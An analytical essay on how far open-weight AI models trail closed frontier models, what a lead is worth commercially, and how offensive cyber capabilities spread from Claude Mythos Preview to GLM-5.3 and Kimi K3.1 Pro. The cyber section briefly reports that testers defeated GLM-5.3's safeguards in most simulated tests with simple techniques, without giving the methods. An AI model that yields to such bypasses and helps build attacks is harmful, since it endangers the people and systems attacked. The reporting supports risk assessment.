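AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on several simulated networks that they had to attack from start to finish. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched the closed Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI also treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because there were only a few. A longer lag on long tasks is still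 plausible, because small differences in reliability add up over many steps.

Another reason for the disagreement is that developers can prepare for public tests by building practice tasks that closely resemble the published questions. They may also fail to remove the questions themselves from their training data. A 2026 analysis of nine public and eight private benchmarks measured the time between a closed model passing a score threshold (usually set every five percentage points) and an open-weight model passing the same one. From about 110 such pairs, it estimated a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

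The thresholds make both figures longer than yaroslavvb's method would, for the reason K2.6 illustrates, but they can't explain the difference between public and private tests. Two flaws in the private testing might explain part of it. People who run private tests often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, to keep the questions away from the developers, and these hosts sometimes run the models slightly badly. Some closed developers also had partial access to supposedly private tests, which would have helped their models pass the thresholds early. Still, the public and private results followed similar trends over time, and it would be surprising if these flaws explained the whole gap of about four months.

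Practical use also suggests that public scores overstate how capable the followers are. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on their own selection of four agent benchmarks, which would mean that Fable 5's lead lasted only about seven weeks. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic's software around the model is better. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

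A developer can even appear to lead if it can choose the test. In August 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, which combines several tests, gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Barry derives a lag of six to seven months from this score in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

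### Whether the lag is changing

On general and mostly public tests, the best open-weight models have stayed roughly two to four and a half months behind since mid-2024.

| Date | Measurement | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Raschka, Llama 3.1 405B | 2.3 months |
| January 2025 | Raschka, DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, average | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI, average since January | 4 months |
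| June 2026 | yaroslavvb, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | Raschka, Kimi K3 | 3.1 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, from METR's task lengths | 4.4 months |
| November 2026 | Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 months |

The rows use different scales, so differences between them mean little. The two averages from Epoch AI are easier to compare. In October 2025, Epoch AI found a lag of three months and a performance gap of about seven points. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a lag of four months and a gap of eight points, and called the gap slightly larger than before. The 90% interval for the eight-point gap is 7 to 11, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions, so there may have been no real change.

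The four-month lag and eight-point gap for May 2026 are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI compares eight points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, so a follower eight points behind should lag by more than four months. The scores in the table also give longer lags, 5.7 months for Kimi K2.5 and five months for K2.6. Counting near-ties as matches would shorten the lag, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

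In cybersecurity, the lag shrank and then seems to have levelled off. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months by comparing the length of the hacking tasks models can complete. In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the lag had broadly held. K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. The lag from June to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights is about five months.

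Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones halves with each era of language models, whereas the table above shows no clear trend. They define three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of each. Llama 3.1 405B caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo almost 17 months after OpenAI began selling access to it. An updated R1 caught up with o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 caught up with Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

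Being a forward measurement is a strength, but it has only three data points, and they depend on the choice of starting model. The first era starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which GPT-4 overtook two weeks after OpenAI began selling it. In the third era, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and no open-weight model matched it for six months. If the third era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the lead shortens from 8.5 months in the second era to 6 in the third.

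The analysis of 17 benchmarks and yaroslavvb's data show the lag moving in opposite directions. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. In yaroslavvb's data, it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has shrunk since. They can both be right about the models they measured, because V3 and R1 came out less than four weeks apart. V3 doesn't reason at length before answering, and yaroslavvb used a version of the index made up of hard current tests, on which such models do badly. On Epoch AI's scores from October 2025, V3 was only three and a half months behind, since o1-preview was the first closed model to reach its level. A trend that starts at the turn of 2025 therefore depends heavily on which DeepSeek model and which index it starts from.

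Extrapolation has not worked well so far. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted from the shrinking gap that open-weight models would catch up on that date, but Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days for the same day. Extrapolating Mozilla's figures gives a similar forecast. The length of task that open-weight models can do doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, and at those rates the lag would disappear in about 11 months.

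When the frontier speeds up, a follower whose lag stays the same in months falls further behind in what its models can do. If the length of tasks that closed models can do doubles every seven months, a lag of 4.4 months means they can do tasks 1.55 times as long as the follower's models can. If it doubles every 5.5 months, the same lag means tasks 1.74 times as long.

### Open-weight, Chinese and low-budget developers

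The lag of open-weight models, the lag of China and the lag of developers with less money overlap at present, but they have not always done so. People often treat the first as the same as the second or the third.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four key open-weight releases for 2023, all from Meta or the French company Mistral. Meta, one of the largest compute investors, trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. That model's 71-day lag behind the closed frontier therefore shows how fast a very rich company could catch up, but not how fast a company with a smaller budget could. All four releases on Lambert's list for 2026, up to October, come from Chinese companies.

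**Chinese and American models.** Chinese developers now lead among open-weight models. By Raschka's figures for 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly three months further behind than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon also has plenty of money. Including closed Chinese models might shorten China's lag, but the effect wasn't visible in 2025. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index that September, slightly below an open-weight model the company had released two months earlier.

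According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials and executives relied on estimates that China lagged by 6 to 12 months until Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026. K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), which is much less than the headline's claim. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found K3 significantly below the latest frontier models. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and GLM-5.2 reached 11. The later steps are harder, so the step counts understate the gap.

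Money alone doesn't keep a company at the frontier. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, three points below the leaders. According to Mantell and Stewart, that was the closest Google had come since February. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored 157 in early September, a level OpenAI reached in March if scores from May and October are comparable. Flash models are Google's smaller ones, so Google may have been capable of more. Still, Google is one of the two largest users of AI compute, and for much of the year its released models were about as far behind as those of the open-weight leaders.

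Epoch AI's tables show the effect of compute itself through models that matched a closed model with far less of it. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B passed the June 2023 version of GPT-4 after 12 months, with a seventh of the training compute. DeepSeek V3 passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet after six months with an eighth of the compute, and the May 2025 version of R1 passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months, also with an eighth. The lag halved twice across these three cases, but it didn't keep halving. Kimi K2.5, which used about an eleventh of the compute that Epoch AI speculatively estimates for GPT-5, was still two points short of GPT-5 after 5.7 months. The first open-weight model to pass GPT-5 took 8.4 months.

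These pairs are hand-picked and their compute figures are uncertain, but all the waits are much shorter than the roughly two years it would take algorithms improving 2.8-fold a year to make up for an eightfold difference in compute. At the 16-fold yearly catch-up rate Scher found, the wait would be nine months, much closer to these cases. The pairs are also better evidence about cheap training runs than about developers with little money, since Alibaba is a very large company.

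### Frontier performance on one graphics card

The best-known measurement for individuals, an August 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is that models that can run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier AI within a year or less. Such models can still be far behind the current frontier. By Mozilla's count, in September 2026 the best model that fits on one GPU was 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best one that fits on a single server was 10 points below.

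However, a company such as Alibaba or Google, not the owner of the graphics card, trained the model and released it for free. The training often took far more compute than the model's size suggests.

No one seems to have measured the lag for people who train general-purpose models on a personal budget, probably because none of them has yet matched a recent frontier model. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $210 million at the price Gundlach and colleagues assume. By the lag formula, a developer with $1,000 would have to wait about nine years to train an equally capable model if compute efficiency rises 3.92-fold a year, or about four years at Scher's median rate for algorithms. Compute-limited actors have done much better in fields where even frontier models are cheap to train, such as protein structure prediction.

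### Who was first

Since the end of 2024, only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, all large compute investors, have set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index. xAI held the record for a month in 2025, after Grok 4 scored 0.2 points above o3 in July, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the major new kinds of capability since GPT-4 have also come from these companies.

| Advance | First developer | Open-weight match |
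|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering | OpenAI, o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025, or its May 2025 update |
| Reliable coding agents | Anthropic, Claude Code, May 2025, and Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 |
| Turning software flaws into working attacks | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 (at the level of Mythos 5) |

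The last row is based on a review of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, in which Epoch AI called Mythos Preview a major advance in developing exploits. AISI also considered the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it had seen.

Coding agents are the least clear case. The startup Cognition showed its agent Devin in March 2024, more than a year before Anthropic's general release of Claude Code. Cloutier and colleagues mention the demonstration but credit Anthropic with the first product that combined a good enough model with good enough software around it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. Anthropic had largely stayed out of the contest over reasoning benchmarks while it worked on coding. A company with less compute than its main rivals could evidently be first by concentrating on one use.

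Smaller developers have also led in narrow areas. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked first in front-end coding, leading in six of seven categories, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led on CyberGym. Pilz and colleagues allow for such exceptions when they say that large compute investors discover new capabilities first. But these were top scores on tasks other models could already do. In these records, no developer with a budget as small as Moonshot's or Z.ai's introduced a new general capability.

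### Unreleased models

All these lags start from the day a leader released its model, and the leader had the capability before then. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate a delay of 114 days between Mythos and the release of Fable 5, on the assumption that Mythos finished training in mid-February. Followers also hold models back for a while, so the two delays partly offset each other:

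public lag = actual lag + follower's delay − leader's delay

The public waited at most 148 days for an open-weight model to match Fable 5. Adding 114 days and subtracting however long Moonshot had K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights gives a lag of up to 262 days, or 8.6 months, which could be nearly double the public wait.

The leaders may now be delaying their releases longer. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and some want to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back.

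If leaders started waiting four months longer before each release and followers changed nothing, a four-month public lag would fall to zero even though no follower had caught up. If leaders never released their best models, open-weight models could overtake the public frontier while the actual lead grew. A shrinking public lag in 2027 would therefore be ambiguous unless companies also disclosed when their models finished training.

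Followers also have reasons to delay releases. In August Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, which would make its lag look longer. Cloutier and colleagues doubt that safety testing explains how quickly followers have caught up recently, since OpenAI held GPT-4 back for almost twice as long as they estimate Mythos was held back. Their objection is fair for releases up to the summer of 2026, but it can't apply to models that Anthropic and OpenAI were still holding back in November.

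## What a lead is worth commercially

Followers have usually matched the leaders' released models within months, so a lead pays only if the leader earns enough in that time or keeps its customers afterwards. The company with the most compute isn't guaranteed to do either. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's finances, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.7 times OpenAI's. Yet OpenAI had probably started the year with considerably more compute than Anthropic.

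### Thresholds and rank

Some products are worth nothing until they are good enough. Tucker and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which can't become a mass product below a certain level of performance. If a product needs a score of 50, a leader at 51 has the whole market to itself when its closest follower is at 49. An efficiency gain that lifts only a few firms over such a threshold makes the market more concentrated, even if every firm's model improves. Pilz and colleagues expect the first developers to face little competition, or even hold a monopoly, until training becomes cheap enough for others to follow.

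Coding agents are probably the clearest recent case of a lead's commercial value. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) takes this figure from the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 at the end of September 2025 to 11,900.

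Anthropic never had a monopoly, though, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same coding tests. Most of the revenue also came late. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 caught up with Opus 4.5 in April 2026, but Anthropic's revenue still grew from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). Anthropic had newer models to sell by the second quarter.

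In zero-sum competition, no fixed level of performance is good enough, because the user gains only by doing better than an opponent. Pilz and colleagues mention lawsuits, competition for audiences' attention, and algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster trader can exploit a price difference before anyone else. Fogelson and colleagues add contracts that go to the top-ranked model. A leader can keep winning these even when scores converge, because it is still slightly ahead.

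The value of a slight edge depends on how reliably it decides the outcome. Suppose one model gives the better answer in 51% of comparisons. If a buyer awards each contract after a single comparison, the two models win almost equally often. If the buyer makes 10,000 comparisons first, the better model wins the contract about 98% of the time. A trading firm that makes thousands of similar bets is closer to the second case, so it might pay a lot for a slightly better model.

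The market for models rewards rank to some extent. Programmers who call a model from their own software through an API can often switch to another with little work. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI's share of API spending fell from 23.9% around the release of GPT-6 in September to 5.9% after it released GPT-6.2 in November. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one early tester hated parts of GPT-6.2 and wouldn't recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. OpenAI's total revenue didn't fall, so the share probably describes customers who switch unusually easily. Still, one of the developers with the most compute lost most of its share among these customers within about two months.

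### Customers the leader already has

The same improvement is worth more to a firm with more to sell. Tucker and colleagues call products, customers and market access complements to the technology. If a better model raises subscriber numbers by 5% and each subscriber pays $10 a month, a company with 100 million subscribers earns another $600 million a year, while one with a million earns another $6 million. OpenAI is roughly the size of the larger company. It announced in December 2026 that ChatGPT had over 100 million paying users. It can also earn from people who don't subscribe, through advertising. 虎嗅网 reports that its advertising revenue has risen from $2 billion to $3 billion a year, about 6% of the total.

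Large spenders tend to have such complements already, since firms with many customers had the most reason to invest in AI. But complements make an improvement more valuable only if customers want it. OpenAI's revenue stayed at about $50 billion a year for two months, despite its very large customer base.

Lock-in could let a leader keep its customers after losing its lead. Pilz and colleagues describe how Google built its chatbot Bard into its search engine and office software, which made switching to an equally good rival inconvenient. They add that an early leader can use its profits to reach economies of scale, or try to shut out smaller competitors.

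OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn after a disappointing release but didn't collapse, which may be an example of lock-in. But this covers only two months, and some customers may not have cancelled yet. Shutting others out looks harder than keeping customers. OpenAI had decided to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool, but reversed the decision, 虎嗅网 reports. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, a supplier gains little from refusing a customer who can buy something similar elsewhere.

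Business customers can also switch models or use several at once. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* (Falconer, 2026) cites an Andreessen Horowitz survey in which 37% of enterprises were running five or more models. The survey is only rough evidence, since it comes from an investor and Falconer works for a software vendor, but it doesn't suggest a winner-take-all market.

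Lambert thinks companies switch models less often than most coverage implies, since they often set up an open model once and never replace it. This lock-in also helps followers, because a company that has moved its routine work to a cheap model may not move it back when the leader releases a better one.

### Cheap models that are good enough

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Ember at 36 on its Intelligence Index and Meta's larger Muse Wonder at 44. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Wonder, so a customer whose work Ember can handle could save about 98% by choosing it over Wonder.

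Meta is a large compute investor, so a cheap model doesn't have to come from a follower. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at an industry conference said cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with open models, had kept their bills down. By the time a follower matches last year's best model, the leaders may already sell that level of performance cheaply.

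Some large customers are nonetheless moving work to open models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on a *Financial Times* report, says that the American telecoms company AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models. AT&T moves a task to an open model if accuracy doesn't noticeably drop. It wants to run 70% of its workload on open models within a year, which would halve the closed models' share from about 60% to 30%.

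Total use is growing quickly, however. The dating app Tinder estimated in January that it would spend $1 million on AI in 2026, and by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. If a customer's use grows tenfold while the closed models' share of it falls from 60% to 30%, the customer still uses closed models five times as much as before, so the leaders can earn more even as they lose share.

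Tinder's technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, doesn't want another tenfold increase and has started sending some users' requests to open models. He thinks today's frontier models are good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks. If he is right, higher scores are worth little to Tinder on those tasks, and an open model only needs to reach a fixed level to compete for them.

It is hard to tell how common such switching is. 中财网's *企业转向'够用就好'开源AI 成本降九成性能已满足需求* (2026) reports that over half of the traffic through a gateway run by the web company Vercel went to open-weight models in August. But gateway users have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Epoch AI has a similar worry about OpenRouter, another such service, because most Claude users probably don't go through it.

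Interviews with companies suggest that the change is less advanced. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) found in August that open-weight models were far from the norm in large companies outside some niches, such as highly regulated industries. An engineer at the consulting firm PwC said that clients constantly asked about them but that he didn't yet see them used at scale. Besides the attraction of price, one software executive told Kulp that an open model avoids the risk of depending on an AI company that might launch a competing product.

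Followers can also specialise, and Pilz and colleagues expect competition from the leaders to push smaller companies to do so. Lambert has heard from several companies that want small, fast models for the repetitive parts of an agent's work, and considers this market badly underserved. He also thinks most existing models for fields such as mathematics or biology aren't specialised enough. Good general-purpose models aren't a safe business for followers, because only the most successful open models get significant use.

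### What the leaders earn

Anthropic and OpenAI provide the best evidence on whether customers still pay for the most capable models, though the two companies' accounts are hard to compare. OpenAI is a private company, and most of its figures come from leaks. Its second- and third-quarter results in this table are calculated from reported ratios.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
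| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth between them | 45% | almost 50% |
| Latest reported operating result | 11% profit margin, after adjustments | $13.5 billion quarterly loss |

Anthropic's growth slowed markedly from the previous quarter, when its revenue more than doubled. Williams wonders whether demand for its coding tool and other products is nearing saturation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, instead blames a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them.

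The table gives some support to Mowshowitz. The two companies' combined revenue grew by about 46% in the third quarter, so the market doesn't look saturated. But OpenAI released GPT-6 only in September, so the new model can't explain most of OpenAI's growth in a quarter that began in July.

OpenAI's growth then stopped. The company had hoped to end the year with annualized revenue of at least $70 billion, but at the end of November the figure was still about $50 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that insiders blame this on customers not spending more, largely because of GPT-6.2. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new model very smart but admitted that the company had much to do to make its models easier to work with. Customers evidently didn't pay more for intelligence alone. This isn't good evidence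 of a practical ceiling, though, because one tester complained that the model was almost unusable for really complex tasks.

Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue should help distinguish between the two explanations. If it speeds up while OpenAI's stays flat, customers are probably following the better model. If both stall, saturation becomes more likely.

### Repaying the spending

Whether a lead of a few months can repay its cost depends heavily on what happens after it ends. Let Π be the extra monthly profit from being ahead and T the length of the lead in months. Suppose that once a follower catches up, the extra profit shrinks by a fraction δ each month as customers leave. The lead then earns, in total:

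Π·(T + 1/δ)

A four-month lead is worth four months of extra profit if every customer leaves as soon as it ends, nine months if δ is 20%, and 24 months if δ is 5%. To recover a cost of $5 billion, roughly what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, the leader would need extra profit of $1.25 billion, $560 million or $210 million a month, respectively. With these numbers, slower customer losses help the leader much more than an extra month or two of lead.

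In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute costs by $6 billion, or $2 billion a month. If 25% of that came from being ahead, that share would repay $5 billion in ten months. Most of the measured leads are shorter than that, but repayment is still feasible if customers leave slowly after rivals catch up.

Future spending is much larger. Tully counts $630 billion in Anthropic's contracts for computing capacity, and the company can't cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The $441 billion alone is six and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Williams estimates that the company needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup such spending. If revenue kept growing 45% a quarter, it would reach a rate of $200 billion a year in about nine months, but at 10% a quarter it would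 take almost three years.

In Lambert's view, the price of a task falls dramatically once an open model can do it, but the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and many people, including Lambert, still pay for them. New uses can appear even when performance is close to its ceiling. Tucker and colleagues point to face recognition, which became accurate enough for the Chinese payment service Alipay to let customers authorise payments with their faces. On this view, the leaders need not worry much that each lead is short, as long as the next one is worth more.

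Fogelson and colleagues are more doubtful, arguing that exponentially growing investment brings only a temporary advantage unless customers value something that has no upper limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. The commercial case for further spending therefore depends on what customers will pay for, and a leader that has to keep finding new tasks must find ones whose value grows as fast as its costs.

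So far, Anthropic has managed this. Its revenue per dollar of compute spending rose from about $0.70 in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates almost $10 billion in compute and infrastructure spending for the third quarter, which would lower the ratio to about $1.70 if the estimate covers the same costs as the earlier figures.

Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue a singularly important measure because a developer whose revenue stops growing will eventually be unable to keep raising its compute budget, and its compute lead over its followers may then shrink. OpenAI shows early signs of this pressure. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than it planned, and has cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. But a source told *Fortune* that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet.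 If most of that is cash, OpenAI could keep losing money at this rate for almost three years before it had to cut spending.

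## How dangerous capabilities are discovered and then spread

When a follower matches a leader's model, the leader may lose some customers. If the model can also help someone break into computer networks or design a pathogen, the follower's success affects everyone else too. Pilz and colleagues expect large compute investors to reach most of the dangerous capabilities first, as with useful ones, and others to follow as training gets cheaper. They use the term "critical period" for the time between a capability's discovery and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people, which is the time available to prepare.

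However, a developer may not notice what its model can do. Without rigorous testing, it may release the model and discover a dangerous capability only when people misuse it, which leaves no time to prepare.

Specialised models are the main exception to this order. The final training run of a model like AlphaFold costs only about $1,000, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools, such as models that predict how viral proteins interact with their hosts, could help someone develop a bioweapon. A university group could therefore discover such a capability before any large company does, and a lack of money for compute would hold back almost nobody who wanted to reproduce it. (A lack of data or expertise still might.)

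For general-purpose models, training costs alone would make the critical period long. At the rates assumed earlier, the lag formula implies that a criminal group with $100,000 would have to wait over six years to match a $500 million training run. But the group doesn't have to train anything if another developer publishes a model's weights. The critical period then ends when some developer both reaches the capability and releases the weights, so its length depends on the budgets and decisions of companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot.

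### The cyber case of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same capability, so it gave the model only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential access and notes that only a few major technology companies received it.

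Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as extraordinary, but others tested it too. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British institute AISI, reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

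That estimate mostly concerns turning known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded for 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws given the same spending.

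In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that the jump was roughly what one would expect from a larger model and the time that had passed, and that the real change was being able to make models larger again. If so, the discovery fits Pilz and colleagues' account well, because it came from training at a scale that followers couldn't yet afford.

The followers narrowed the gap over the summer. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get around its restrictions, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards.

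SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of its gains came from later training, so Z.ai did not have to pay for a new pre-training run. Z.ai said the model's hacking ability grew unexpectedly fast, which is a little odd because Axios reports that the company had trained it specifically to find security flaws.

By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues judged that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, but their result is consistent with that of government testers at CAISI, who reported that the safeguards on the previous model, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help develop attacks.

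Moonshot tried to limit the danger in a different way. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

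| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, which suggests that much of the skill comes with general coding ability. Without them, though, the model would have scored higher than DeepSeek's, which is also open. Moonshot says it doesn't want its open releases to extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*), and by its own figures it kept to that aim. But one developer's restraint can't lower the level of capability that is freely available, because an attacker can download DeepSeek's model instead.

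### How long the interval was

The length of the critical period depends on when the capability was discovered and which open-weight model first matched it.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of Mythos Preview, 7 April | Release of GLM-5.3's weights, late August | 4.7 months |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview, 7 April | Release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, 4 November | 6.9 months |
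| Assumed end of Mythos' training, mid-February | Release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, 4 November | 8.6 months |

GLM-5.3 probably came too early to count as a match. It scored about the same as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on CyberGym, but 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% on ExploitBench, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have essentially reached the maximum useful score on CyberGym, so a tie there is weak evidence of equal ability. GLM-5.3 also ranks below Mythos Preview in Barry's comparison on Epoch AI's cyber index.

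The case that Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up with Mythos Preview is better, because in AISI's tests it matched Mythos 5, a modestly stronger model. But AISI ran few tests, and Moonshot says its model is still behind the best closed ones. If K3.1 Pro falls short on other tests, the critical period for Mythos Preview's full abilities may not have ended.

Epoch AI's trend allows a rough check. If open-weight models normally stay four to seven months behind the trend line, as AISI's measurements suggest, and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of it, open-weight models should have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. Perhaps open-weight developers sped up, or AISI's networks overstate K3.1 Pro's capabilities. Mythos Preview may also have been less far ahead than Epoch AI's central estimate. If it was three months ahead, the bottom of the interval, the expected wait is seven to ten months,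 which is consistent with the second row of the table.

The best estimate is therefore about seven months, though anything from five to nine would be unsurprising. It rests on a single case, in a field where followers could make large gains through cheap training after pre-training. A capability that depends more on pre-training might take longer to spread.

Some organizations could also prepare better than others during those seven months. Glasswing's partners could start working with the model in April, while a hospital or a small software company could read about it but had to prepare with weaker tools.

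### Defending with a better model

Pilz and colleagues hope leaders can use the critical period, and the performance advantage that remains after it, for defence. A leader's model could find flaws in important software before weaker models can exploit them. Glasswing is the first large test of this idea, and Fasano and colleagues report that its partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

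Such a search has to be very thorough, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose that a program has 50 flaws, that defenders find and fix each one with probability p, and that an attacker's weaker model finds each remaining flaw with probability q. If all of these are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one is:

1 − (1 − q(1 − p))⁵⁰

With q = 50%, the attacker succeeds 72% of the time if the defenders fix 95% of the flaws, and 22% of the time if they fix 99%. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence is pessimistic. If the stronger model finds nearly everything the weaker one would find, the defenders can miss many flaws without much harm, because the attacker misses them too.

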